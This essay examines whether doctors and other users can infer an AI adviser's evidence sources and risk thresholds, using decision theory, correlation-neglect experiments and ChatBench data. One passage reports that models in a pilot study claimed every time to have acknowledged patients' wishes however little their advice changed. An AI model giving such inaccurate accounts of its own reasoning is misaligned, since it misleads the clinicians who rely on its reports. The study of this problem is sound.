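# Whether people can learn an AI adviser's information sources and risk preferences

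## What an AI adviser's recommendation leaves out

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. It may be a language model that answers in ordinary prose or a statistical tool that raises an alarm on a hospital ward. How much its advice should count depends on its information sources and its risk preference, which a recommendation rarely shows. Information sources are anything the advice is based on, including training data, case records, retrieved documents and the user's own words. Risk preference is how the adviser trades expected gain against the chance or size of loss. Many of the worked examples come from medicine, where decision analysts have tried since the 1950s to separate how likely an outcome is from how much people mind it, as Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) recount in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*.

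A doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient who has a fever and may have a serious infection. She has examined him, written a note and read one blood test. An AI system connected to the hospital's records shows her only the word "treat". She does not know which records the system used. It may have used the blood test she has just read, her own note, or old scans she has never opened. She also does not know how it weighs missing an infection against treating the patient needlessly. Both the records it used and how it weighs these errors affect how much its recommendation should change her view.

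### Evidence, probability and preferences

The recommendation "Treat" combines three things. The first is the evidence, which includes the temperature, the blood test and the earlier patients in the training data. The second is the probability of infection that the system calculates from this evidence. The third is a set of preferences over outcomes, which determine whether that probability is high enough to act on. Decision analysts express these preferences as utilities, numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, likewise treats judging what is likely, valuing it and making the trade-off as separate jobs that a decision aid could help with. He complains that most aids give an answer and then justify it.

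A doctor who disagrees with an AI system's recommendation cannot tell whether she disagrees with its probability estimate or with how it weighs the drug's risks. She may have a result that the system lacks. Or she may accept its estimate but think the drug is too hard on this patient's kidneys, in which case the estimate is still useful to her even though the recommendation is not.

Uncertainty about the evidence behind a tool's output has already caused trouble in practice. The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial product that scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its accuracy was no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review puts the accuracy at 62% on data from before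 patients met the criteria for sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the data reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. If she is right, a worried doctor's order for a blood culture can raise the patient's score, which the doctor may then mistake for an independent opinion.

Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings and published on its benefits for patients. The company has since updated the product. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays and reports an area under the curve (the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without) of 0.82 to 0.92, though with many false alarms. The updated model ranks patients respectably, but that alone does not show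 that their doctors learned anything new from the score.

Counting the same evidence twice can make the doctor overconfident. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), so a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.2 has log-odds of about −1.39. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Suppose the doctor starts with a 0.2 probability of infection and reads a test result that is four times as common in infected patients as in healthy ones. The result adds ln 4, about 1.39, and brings her to 0.5. If the system's "treat" recommendation rests on that same result and she counts it again, she reaches 0.8 with no new evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of the adviser's evidence that the decision maker already has information overlap.

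Showing her the probability would help if it is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.2, for example, happen about 20% of the time. Researchers check calibration by comparing predicted rates with observed ones. *Large Language Model Decision Support for Cranial CT in Pediatric Head Trauma* does this and reports that its prediction model showed acceptable agreement overall, with some deviation among intermediate-risk patients, where many close decisions fall. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that gave every patient the ward's average infection rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish one patient's risk from another's.

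### The decision threshold

Suppose that treating an infected patient gains B, compared with leaving the infection alone, and that treating a healthy patient costs C. If the probability of infection is p, treatment has an expected gain of pB and an expected cost of (1−p)C. It is worth giving when pB is at least (1−p)C, which rearranges to:

p ≥ C/(B + C)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which the adviser recommends acting. Pauker and Kassirer brought the idea into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is harm, in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). The formula assumes that no further test is available and that the utilities do not depend on p.

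If the ratio of C to B is 1 to 4, the threshold is 0.2, and if C and B are equal, it is 0.5. For a patient with a 0.3 chance of infection, an adviser using the first ratio recommends treatment and an adviser using the second recommends against it. Neither has made a mistake, and both have the same evidence and estimate the same probability.

Real thresholds vary far more than that. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* shows that a threshold of 5% implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly.

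In log-odds the rule becomes ln(p/(1−p)) ≥ ln(C/B). The left side is the evidence, the right side is the preferences, and "treat" shows only that the left is at least as large as the right. One recommendation can't determine the right side, though many recommendations about patients of known risk could. Even if the doctor wants to ignore the system's preferences and use its advice only as evidence about the infection, she needs to know its threshold to interpret "treat". If the threshold is 0.5, "treat" means that the probability is at least 0.5, but if the threshold is 0.2, the probability could be 0.21.

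The adviser's threshold may also differ from the patient's. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of the disease. In their model, the threshold rises in proportion to that weight, so a patient who minds the treatment twice as much needs twice the probability before accepting it.

Publishing the threshold only partly solves the problem. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* describes a tool that recommended a mental health referral when the risk of postpartum depression exceeded 30%. Patients did not understand why the threshold was 30%, and one assumed that preventive treatment would start at 75 or 80. By the formula, a 30% threshold means that a missed case counts a little over twice as much as a needless referral. If patients were told this weighting,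 they could at least disagree with it.

### Other routes to the same advice

People often use "cautious" to describe both an adviser with a low threshold and a risk-averse one, but the two are different. Risk aversion concerns how a chooser values different amounts. Suppose a chooser's utility is the square root of the dollars received, and a gamble offers a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays $50 on average, and its expected utility is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0, which is 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so $25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the chooser values as much as the gamble. This chooser would take a sure $40, with a utility of about 6.3, over the gamble and give up $10 on average.

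The treatment threshold doesn't require such a curve. An adviser that values every dollar equally will still recommend treatment when the probability of infection is 0.2 if a missed infection costs four times as much as a needless treatment. B and C are utilities, so they already include any curvature.

Two other kinds of chooser would also take the $40. One values every dollar equally but is pessimistic, believing that the gamble pays off only 30% of the time and is therefore worth $30. A track record would show this error, because gambles the chooser rates at 30% would pay off half the time. The other is an adviser who earns a $15 fee whenever the client takes the sure payment, and so compares $55 with $50. Without the fee, this adviser would recommend the gamble. The risk-averse chooser's probabilities would match the track record, and their advice would not depend on a fee, but in this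 one choice all three recommend the $40.

A case in Yu and colleagues shows how a party's interests can shape a language model's recommendation. The patient is a 14-year-old boy who is short, though not extremely so, and has no known condition that explains it. Whether to give him growth hormone is controversial. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same case three times, telling it to take the perspective of the treating physician, the insurance company or the parents. *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (Harvard Magazine, 2025), an account of a talk by one of the researchers, Isaac Kohane, reports that the model recommended treatment as the endocrinologist and gave a scientifically grounded rationale for refusing it as the insurer. The researchers assigned these roles openly, so the case is not evidence that any vendor has done so in secret. But someone reading only the insurer's answer could not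 tell from the text that a different instruction would have reversed it.

Models give different advice even when nobody assigns them a role. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two patient vignettes with no stated preferences. On a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive), GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. The exact gap deserves little weight because the study is a pilot and the models scored their own aggressiveness.

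### Disclosure, explanation and faithful explanation

There are several easily confused ways to tell the doctor more. One is disclosure, which gives her a fact about the adviser, such as whose records it learned from, how often it errs, who pays for it or what its threshold is. A paper led by Kohane, from a project on responsible AI in health care, makes one proposal of this kind. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes labels that would show whether a tool favours, say, saving costs or aggressive treatment.

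An explanation gives a reason for one recommendation, such as "treat, because of the fever and the blood test", but that reason may not be what led the system to the recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. A recommendation can be right or wrong whether or not its explanation is faithful.

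In Basu's pilot, when the vignette included a statement of what the patient wanted, all four models reported every time that they had acknowledged it. Their aggressiveness scores moved on average by 13% to 27% of the maximum possible shift. Some small shifts may be medically right, since a patient's wishes do not always change the best treatment. But the models reported acknowledging those wishes however much their scores moved, so the reports gave almost no information about how much the wishes had affected the recommendation.

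Faithfulness is harder to test than to define. Nobody can watch the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical proxy, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the system attributes "treat" to the fever, the doctor should be better able to guess its advice for the same patient without a fever. This test suits her needs, but Herrewijnen and colleagues are wary of tests that alter the input. A language model may change its answer because of a missing comma, which makes a trivial change look like a cause. It may also keep its answer after losing the words it cited, because it can fall back on what it absorbed in training. They accept this second result as a sign of an unfaithful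 explanation. Any proxy must be able to produce a result that counts against the explanation, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls independence.

### Questioning a colleague and questioning a model

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer. As well as reasons for single cases, the pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths and limits, its point of view and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

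A colleague can answer such questions usefully. If he tells the doctor that he has not seen this morning's blood test, she can check the chart. If he admits that he treats early because he fears missing an infection, she can compare that with years of watching him work. He can also tell her that he is unsure. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complains in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. Physicians' stated values diverge from their clinical decisions too, as Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. But the colleague does not need perfect insight into himself for his answers to be useful, because the doctor can check them against so much else that she knows.

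Some software has a setting that she could look up. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each health system chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic recommended 25 for initial evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. To work out from that threshold how a hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms, she would first have to find out how often patients with that score turn out to have sepsis, because the score is not an absolute probability. If it were, a threshold of 25 would imply that the hospital counts a missed case as three times worse than a false alarm.

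A language model has no such dial for weighing errors. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across a vast body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it responds, using example answers that people write or people's rankings of its outputs. Yu and colleagues note that InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, was fine-tuned with the help of only about 40 contractors. Those people's judgements shape the model's later advice, but none of them set a value for B or C. Developers also publish principles, and Chandak and colleagues cite Anthropic's, under which its models should weigh autonomy against protection from harm, among other things. But a list of things to weigh doesn't specify how many needless treatments are worth one missed infection. Whatever rate the model applies in practice is spread across its parameters, and GPT-3 already had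 175 billion of them.

The doctor can still type the question, and the model will answer fluently. Herrewijnen and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about that answer: the model generates it the same way it generated "treat", without access to information about how it produced that first output. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that the wording of a prompt can change how models describe their own states while the functional state stays fixed. The answer may still be correct, but only a comparison with what the model does can establish that.

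Asking an AI adviser for its recommendation again also won't show whether human experts disagree about the answer. Chandak and colleagues put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each, and to 25 physicians. In the typical case, 11 of the models made the same choice all ten times. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A doctor who asked one of these models ten times and got "treat" every time would learn that the model is consistent, but not that half of her colleagues might have advised against treatment.

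## Theory of information sources in advice

Ten identical answers from one model rest on the same evidence, so a doctor should count them as roughly one. Even a single answer should count for less if it rests on evidence she has already used. She can't work out how much to change her view from the model's accuracy score alone, because the score doesn't account for what she already knows.

Amin and colleagues give an example in which this makes a large difference. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag from either raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because most flags are false alarms when so few people have the disease. If the two work from independent evidence, such as a bedside examination and a large set of past laboratory results, two flags raise it to 83.1%. If they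 instead read the same X-ray and always flag the same people, the second flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%, even though the AI system is just as accurate as before.

### What a signal adds

Amin and colleagues treat advice as a signal and measure its worth by how much it can reduce expected loss, where loss is a number for how badly a decision turns out. If L₀ is the lowest expected loss a person can achieve without any signal, the value of a signal S is:

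v(S) = L₀ − (lowest expected loss with S)

For someone who already has information H, what matters is the marginal value of the AI's signal A:

v(A | H) = v(H, A) − v(H)

Both quantities assume that she uses her signals as well as anyone could. Neither can be negative, since she could always ignore a useless signal. The marginal value can be far below the value of the signal alone, as with the shared X-ray, or far above it. In the rare-disease example, neither flag alone may justify treatment, so each is worth almost nothing without the other. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two values can be any number from zero upwards. A ranking of AI systems by accuracy therefore need not match a ranking by how much they help a particular doctor.

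People also combine signals badly. For squared error and a family of similar losses, Amin and colleagues show that the gain a person actually gets from the AI is

gain = v(A | H) − penalty

where the penalty measures how far her decisions fall, on average, from the best ones she could have made with the same signals.

Suppose a person is estimating a quantity and her loss is the squared error. Her expected loss is 1 with no evidence and 0.5 with her own evidence. The AI's signal alone would lower it from 1 to 0.67, so the signal's value is 0.33. But she already has 80% of the evidence behind the signal, which reduces its marginal value to 0.007 under the bell-curve assumptions that Amin and colleagues use. If she treats the signal as independent of her own evidence, that mistake adds 0.035 to her expected loss. This outweighs the 0.007 gain, so her expected loss is 0.528 with the advice,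 compared with 0.5 without it.

### Correlation neglect in the laboratory

Correlation neglect means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source, and so counting the shared part twice. The main experimental evidence for it comes from *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019). Enke and Zimmermann asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an unbiased signal. In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75.

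One group saw those four numbers. The other saw the first computer's 12 and then three messages, each averaging that 12 with one of the other numbers: 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because the second could work out the original numbers from the averages. Someone who averaged the four messages would count the 12 several times and answer 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The true number happened to be 10, so the second group came closer in this task. Double-counting moves estimates too far towards whatever the common source reports, so it can raise or lower them.

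Participants knew exactly how the messages arose and had to answer control questions correctly before starting. The two groups still differed in nine of ten tasks, and the group with overlapping messages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of the average performance pay. Most people either corrected for the overlap almost completely or ignored it almost completely. Tripling the stakes made people work longer but did not reduce the error.

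The online appendix to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports median correlation neglect of 0.68 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The median was 0.24 in a version that let people start when they felt ready and 0.39 in another slight variation, so it is less certain how large the neglect is than that it exists. The median fell to zero with only two computers and one averaged message, and rose to 0.25 with two computers and three messages.

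A doctor with one AI adviser faces a harder problem than participants in Enke and Zimmermann's easy condition, even though she also has only two sources and one possible overlap. Enke and Zimmermann told their participants which signal the messages had in common, and its value. The doctor has many pieces of evidence and does not know which of them the system used, so she cannot subtract the shared evidence from its advice.

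### Weighing two opinions with shared evidence

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has an infection. Both answers are equally likely at the start. The evidence consists of cues, each a number drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the true answer. A cue is more informative when the two possible centres are further apart relative to the spread of the curve.

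The human and the AI each see some of the cues, and each adds up the log-odds from the cues they see. The human's capability, τ_H, is the number of cues she sees times the informativeness of each, and the AI's capability, τ_A, is defined the same way. The log-odds of a party with capability τ average τ in the direction of the truth, with a variance of 2τ. If that party decides alone, it is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For example, a party with a capability of 2 is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%.

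Information overlap, λ, is the number of cues both have divided by the number the AI has. It is a share of the AI's evidence, so it can be 1 even when the human knows a great deal that the AI does not. Someone who knows λ and both capabilities should multiply her own log-odds by w_H and the AI's by w_A, then add them:

w_H = (τ_H − τ_A λ)/(τ_H − τ_A λ²)

w_A = τ_H(1 − λ)/(τ_H − τ_A λ²)

If the human and the AI share no cues, both weights are 1 and their log-odds add up. If the AI has some of the human's cues and no others, w_A is 0 and she should ignore it. If the AI has all of her cues and others too, w_H is 0 and she should adopt its estimate.

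Suppose that the doctor and the AI are equally capable and each arrives at log-odds of 1, a probability of 0.73. Both weights are then 1/(1 + λ):

| Overlap λ | Weight on each | Combined log-odds | Probability of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |

A doctor who wants 80% certainty before giving a toxic drug should give it in the first case and withhold it in the other two, even though the AI reported the same probability in all three. Telling her how accurate the AI is would not help in the first case. Kong and colleagues show that when the AI reports a calibrated probability and its evidence is independent of hers, its accuracy should not change the weight she gives the report, because a weak adviser's calibrated probabilities already stay closer to 50%. When their evidence overlaps, accuracy does affect the weights, but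 only in combination with λ.

### How a better adviser can make decisions worse

Kong and colleagues use two parameters, awareness and trust, to describe people who depart from these weights. Awareness is the fraction of the true overlap that a person accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Trust is a further multiplier on the AI's log-odds, so a person with trust of 0.5 gives them half the weight that her beliefs about the overlap justify.

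Consider a doctor with a capability of 2, who is right 84.1% of the time alone. She has full trust and no awareness, so she adds the AI's log-odds to her own. The overlap is 0.8. The formulas in Kong and colleagues give these accuracies as the AI improves:

| AI capability τ_A | AI alone | Doctor with AI, neglecting overlap | Doctor with AI, Bayesian | Most accurate if she neglects overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
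| 0.1 | 58.8% | 83.8% | 84.2% | Doctor alone |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 83.5% | 84.3% | Doctor alone |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 85.4% | 85.4% | Doctor with AI |
| 2.4 | 86.3% | 86.1% | 86.4% | AI alone |

The last column corresponds to three regions: impairment, where the human does best alone; complementarity, where the human and the AI together beat either one; and automation, where the AI does best alone. For someone with full trust who ignores overlap, impairment ends at τ_A = (2λ − 1)τ_H, which is 1.2 here, and automation begins at τ_A = τ_H(1 + √(1 + 8λ))/(4λ), which is about 2.33. As overlap grows, the first threshold rises and the second falls, until complementarity disappears at complete overlap. A Bayesian doctor never does worse with the AI than without it, so impairment comes entirely from how a doctor combines the evidence.

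Between the first two rows, the AI's own accuracy rises by about ten points and the doctor's falls by 0.3. For example, suppose that τ_A is 0.5, her log-odds are 0.6 in favour of infection, and the AI's are 0.8 against it. Her 0.6 already includes most of the AI's evidence against infection, which her other evidence outweighed. The right weights are 0.95 on her log-odds and 0.24 on the AI's, which give 0.38, so infection is still more likely than not. If she adds the two log-odds without weighting them, she gets −0.2 and changes her mind. A slightly stronger AI with the same overlap repeats more of the evidence she already has, and this repeated evidence outweighs her private evidence more often. Once the AI adds enough new evidence, her accuracy gains more from it than it loses from the repetition.

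Lower trust gives some protection. A doctor who halves the AI's log-odds (τ_A = 0.5) is right 84.2% of the time, slightly more often than she would be alone, even though she knows nothing about the overlap. But she would waste part of a strong adviser's evidence, and the AI alone would overtake her at a capability of 2.24 instead of 2.33. The best level of trust therefore depends on the adviser, and general advice to trust AI more, or less, will be wrong for some advisers.

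These losses from neglect are small. Under the formulas, with full trust, they never exceed about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone, whatever the capabilities and the overlap. Larger losses would require overtrust or a different mistake. Ignoring a good adviser can sacrifice far more accuracy. If the AI also had a capability of 2 and all its evidence were new, a doctor who dismissed it would stay at 84.1% instead of reaching 92.1%.

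But these figures measure only whether answers are right or wrong, with a cut-off at 50%. When the doctor and the AI agree, double-counting makes her too confident but cannot change which answer she thinks more likely. In the first example, ignoring a complete overlap raises her probability from 0.73 to 0.88. At equal capabilities (the 2.0 row of the table), ignoring the overlap does not reduce accuracy, but it still inflates every probability. This overconfidence is harmless if her decision threshold is 50% but can be serious if it is 80%. How much she needs to know about the AI's sources therefore depends partly on how she weighs the two possible errors.

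### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues test their model on ChatBench, a dataset from an online experiment in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. The experiment randomly assigned each worker to GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both 2024 models. The estimates use 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, who first answered alone and stated their confidence, then consulted the AI and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

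Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time on the same questions. The workers would have done better by always accepting GPT-4o's answer, so this pairing falls in the automation region. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to tell which did better.

In the main estimate, workers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.285, a little over a quarter of what a Bayesian would give it. A second method gave 0.254. The main estimate depends heavily on how Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence. ChatBench records how often each model answered a question correctly in up to 50 attempts, and they converted that share into log-odds. In about 62% of cases the model was always right or always wrong, and they capped the log-odds at 5.3 in either direction, which corresponds to a probability of 99.5%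 or 0.5%. The workers never saw the results of those attempts. A worker who knew only that GPT-4o is right 88.4% of the time would reasonably assign its answer log-odds of about 2.0, which is 38% of 5.3. Much of the apparent distrust may therefore reflect the workers' lack of access to those results. The finding that they relied too little on GPT-4o is better established because it rests on a direct comparison of scores.

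The data provide little evidence about whether the workers allowed for overlap. One method estimates their awareness at 0.315 and the other at 1, the highest possible value. In principle, awareness can be measured when similar people use two AIs with different overlaps, because only people who correct for overlap will weight the two differently. But the second method estimates the overlap at only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. At equal capabilities, an overlap of 0.07 lowers the correct weight from 1 to 0.93, so a perfectly aware worker and an entirely unaware one behave almost identically.

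The first method gives much larger overlaps, 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, and reverses their order. Both values are also above the theoretical limit. The AI cannot share more cues than the human has, so the overlap λ cannot exceed τ_H/τ_A, which is about 0.19 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for Llama based on their estimated capabilities. Kong and colleagues reasonably prefer the second method for estimating overlap.

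They also conclude that the workers did not neglect overlap completely, mainly because the first method's fit becomes 141 times worse when they force awareness to zero. But this also forces the weight on the worker's own evidence to be exactly 1, so people misjudging their own confidence could produce the same bad fit. They also cite the fact that the estimated overlap is always above zero, which shows that overlap exists but not whether anyone noticed it.

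### Where the assumptions give way

Real evidence rarely comes as many small cues that follow bell curves. Kong and colleagues show that the formulas still hold when cues differ in strength, as long as the totals follow bell curves. They hold only approximately when a single cue, such as a blood culture, nearly settles the matter. The results also depend on both answers being equally likely at the start. When one answer is more likely, as with a rare disease, the regions of impairment and automation can only grow, and complementarity can disappear before the overlap is complete.

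Using the Bayesian weights also requires knowing λ. Amin and colleagues point out that people would need to know the full joint pattern of their own errors and the AI's, including when they and the AI tend to agree and which is more reliable when they disagree. They doubt that people know anything like this in most real settings. Awareness in Kong and colleagues' model runs only from 0 to 1, which leaves out people who imagine more overlap than there is. Assuming complete overlap is not a safe default, because it can lead people to give the AI's advice too little weight. In the first example, a doctor who assumes that the AI has only reread her notes, when it has used old scans she never opened, would stop at 0.73 when the evidence supports 0.88.

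A third assumption is that the advice passes on everything the AI's evidence implies. The word "treat" shows only that the probability has reached the system's threshold. Richer advice can also convey more than a probability. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used the worker's confidence and the AI's success rate on a question to choose between their answers when they disagreed. The rule scored 2.6 points higher than the real workers with GPT-4o but 1.4 points lower with Llama. Unlike the rule, the workers could read Llama's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

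### What a user would need to estimate overlap

A doctor could estimate λ from past cases if, for each one, she had the probability she wrote down before seeing the AI's, the AI's probability, and the patient's true condition. She would convert the probabilities to log-odds and subtract the part that reflects how common infection is. Among patients with the same true condition, λ is the slope of her log-odds on the AI's, meaning how much hers tend to rise when the AI's are one unit higher. She could also estimate both capabilities from the same records. Some studies already collect such data, including a radiology experiment that Kong and colleagues suggest as a next application.

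The 1,160 answers in ChatBench put GPT-4o's overlap between 0.04 and 0.10. If the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, as it usually does, 100 cases would leave a margin of about 0.1 either way, small enough to tell a low overlap from a high one. The doctor would still need to learn the truth about every patient, including those she decided not to treat.

The slope measures dependence, though, and shared evidence is only one cause of dependence. Kong and colleagues estimate an overlap of about 0.20 in maths, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning, and suggest that people and AI rely on the same procedures in maths. But their human measure is the share of all workers who answered a question correctly alone. Some questions are easier for everyone, which would produce a positive slope even if people and models solved them in different ways. The cause of the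 dependence matters a great deal for finding out what the AI has read, but little for weighting its advice, since dependent advice should get less weight whatever the cause.

An estimate of the overlap can also go out of date if the hospital connects a new set of records, or if the doctor begins reading records that the AI also uses. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap should stay roughly stable as AI improves, because a model that draws more cues at random from the same pool picks up old and new evidence in fixed proportions. Two AIs in the same field may also have different overlaps, as the gap between GPT-4o and Llama suggests.

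A list of data sources would be much easier to provide than such a study, and it would help at the extremes. If the AI used only the blood test that the doctor has just read, she would know that it has no new patient data. If it used only scans that she has never seen, she could treat its opinion as mostly new. Between these extremes, the list does not determine λ, because λ depends on how much each source contributed. Suppose that the AI used ten sources and the doctor has read all of them except one scan. By count, the overlap is 0.9. But if each of the nine sources she has read contributed 0.01 to the AI's capability and the scan contributed 0.41, the overlap is 0.18.

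A list of sources is also less detailed than the cues people take from them. Two people reading the same X-ray may notice different things, so they may use different evidence from the same file. The doctor's training and the model's may draw on the same textbooks, which a list of this patient's records would omit. A list of what the AI could open doesn't show what affected its answer, so researchers have developed methods for tracing the sources a model used. Documentation of training data has the same limit because it describes a whole system, while the doctor needs to know about one recommendation.

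It would be more useful to show the doctor the AI's estimate with and without the evidence she already has. Suppose the AI has used the same blood test that multiplied her odds of infection by four, moving her from 20% to 50%. It has also used an old scan whose result is twice as common in infected patients as in healthy ones. Together, the test and the scan move the AI from 20% to 67%. If she treats all of that evidence as new, she multiplies her odds by eight and reaches 89%. If the display also shows that the AI's estimate would have been 33% without the blood test, she can see that the scan alone raised the odds from 1:4 to 1:2. She then doubles her own odds and reaches 67%, which is correct if the test and the scan are independent given whether the patient is infected.

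Subtracting the shared evidence would also be better than knowing λ. In the earlier example, with capabilities of 2 and 0.5 and an overlap of 0.8, knowing the overlap brings the doctor to 84.3%, and subtracting the shared evidence would bring her to 84.7%. Amin and colleagues likewise suggest separating new from redundant information to reduce correlation neglect. A developer can rerun a statistical tool without a particular input, or a language model without a document it was given. Removing a textbook that a language model was trained on is much harder, and the direct way is to retrain the model without it.

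## Theory of risk preferences and aims in advice

After allowing for shared evidence, a doctor still has to work out how likely her patient is to be infected when the adviser recommends treatment. That depends on the adviser's decision threshold, t, which she may not know. Suppose the adviser's probabilities of infection are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1 across patients. The adviser recommends treatment when its probability is at least t, so the patients it recommends treating have an average probability of infection of (1 + t)/2.

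If the doctor's own threshold is 0.7 and she has no other evidence, she should follow "treat" only when that average is at least 0.7, which requires t to be at least 0.4. "Don't treat" implies an average of t/2, which is never above 0.5, so she would always withhold the drug after that advice. An adviser with a threshold below 0.4 therefore can't improve her decisions, even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

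A threshold of 0.7 means that she loses 7 units by treating an uninfected patient for every 3 she gains by treating an infected one. The last column below shows how many of these units she gains per patient, on average, if she makes the best use of the recommendation rather than treating nobody.

| Adviser's threshold t | Average probability after "treat" | Gain per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0 |
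| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

If she thinks t is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, "treat" implies a probability of about 0.66, which is below the midpoint of 0.60 and 0.75 because an adviser with a lower threshold recommends treatment more often. She should then ignore the advice, and if t is really 0.5, she gives up the 0.25.

The distribution of the probabilities also matters. If high-risk patients are rare on a ward, with the number of patients falling linearly to zero as the probability rises to 1, the average probability after "treat" is only (1 + 2t)/3, and she would need t to be at least 0.55.

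### Inferring a threshold from recommendations

The doctor could try to work out t from past recommendations. She needs the infection rate among patients for whom the advice only just switches to "treat". The rate among everyone the adviser recommended treating won't reveal t. With t at 0.2, that rate is 60% on the first ward and 47% on the second. If she has records of patients whose risk she knows from elsewhere, she can look for the lowest risk at which the adviser recommends treatment. The switch will be gradual if the adviser also uses evidence that those records lack.

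Suppose she finds a cut-off of 0.2. The adviser may be calibrated and count a missed infection as four times as bad as a needless treatment. Or it may count the two errors equally, which gives a threshold of 0.5, but overestimate every patient's risk by adding ln 4 to the log-odds. These two advisers recommend the same thing for every patient:

| Actual probability | Estimate of calibrated adviser (threshold 0.2) | Estimate of overestimating adviser (threshold 0.5) | Recommendation of both |
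|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | Don't treat |
| 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.48 | Don't treat |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Treat |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 | Treat |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Treat |

Optimism about how many patients will benefit from treatment thus has the same effect as a low threshold. Varying the stakes doesn't distinguish the two. If the drug becomes twice as harmful, both cut-offs rise from 0.2 to 0.33, because doubling the harm adds ln 2 to both thresholds on the log-odds scale.

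The doctor needs only an adviser's cut-off to interpret "treat", but the cause of that cut-off matters when she wants to change the advice. If she tells both advisers to use her threshold of 0.7, the calibrated one will recommend treatment from 0.7 and the other from about 0.37.

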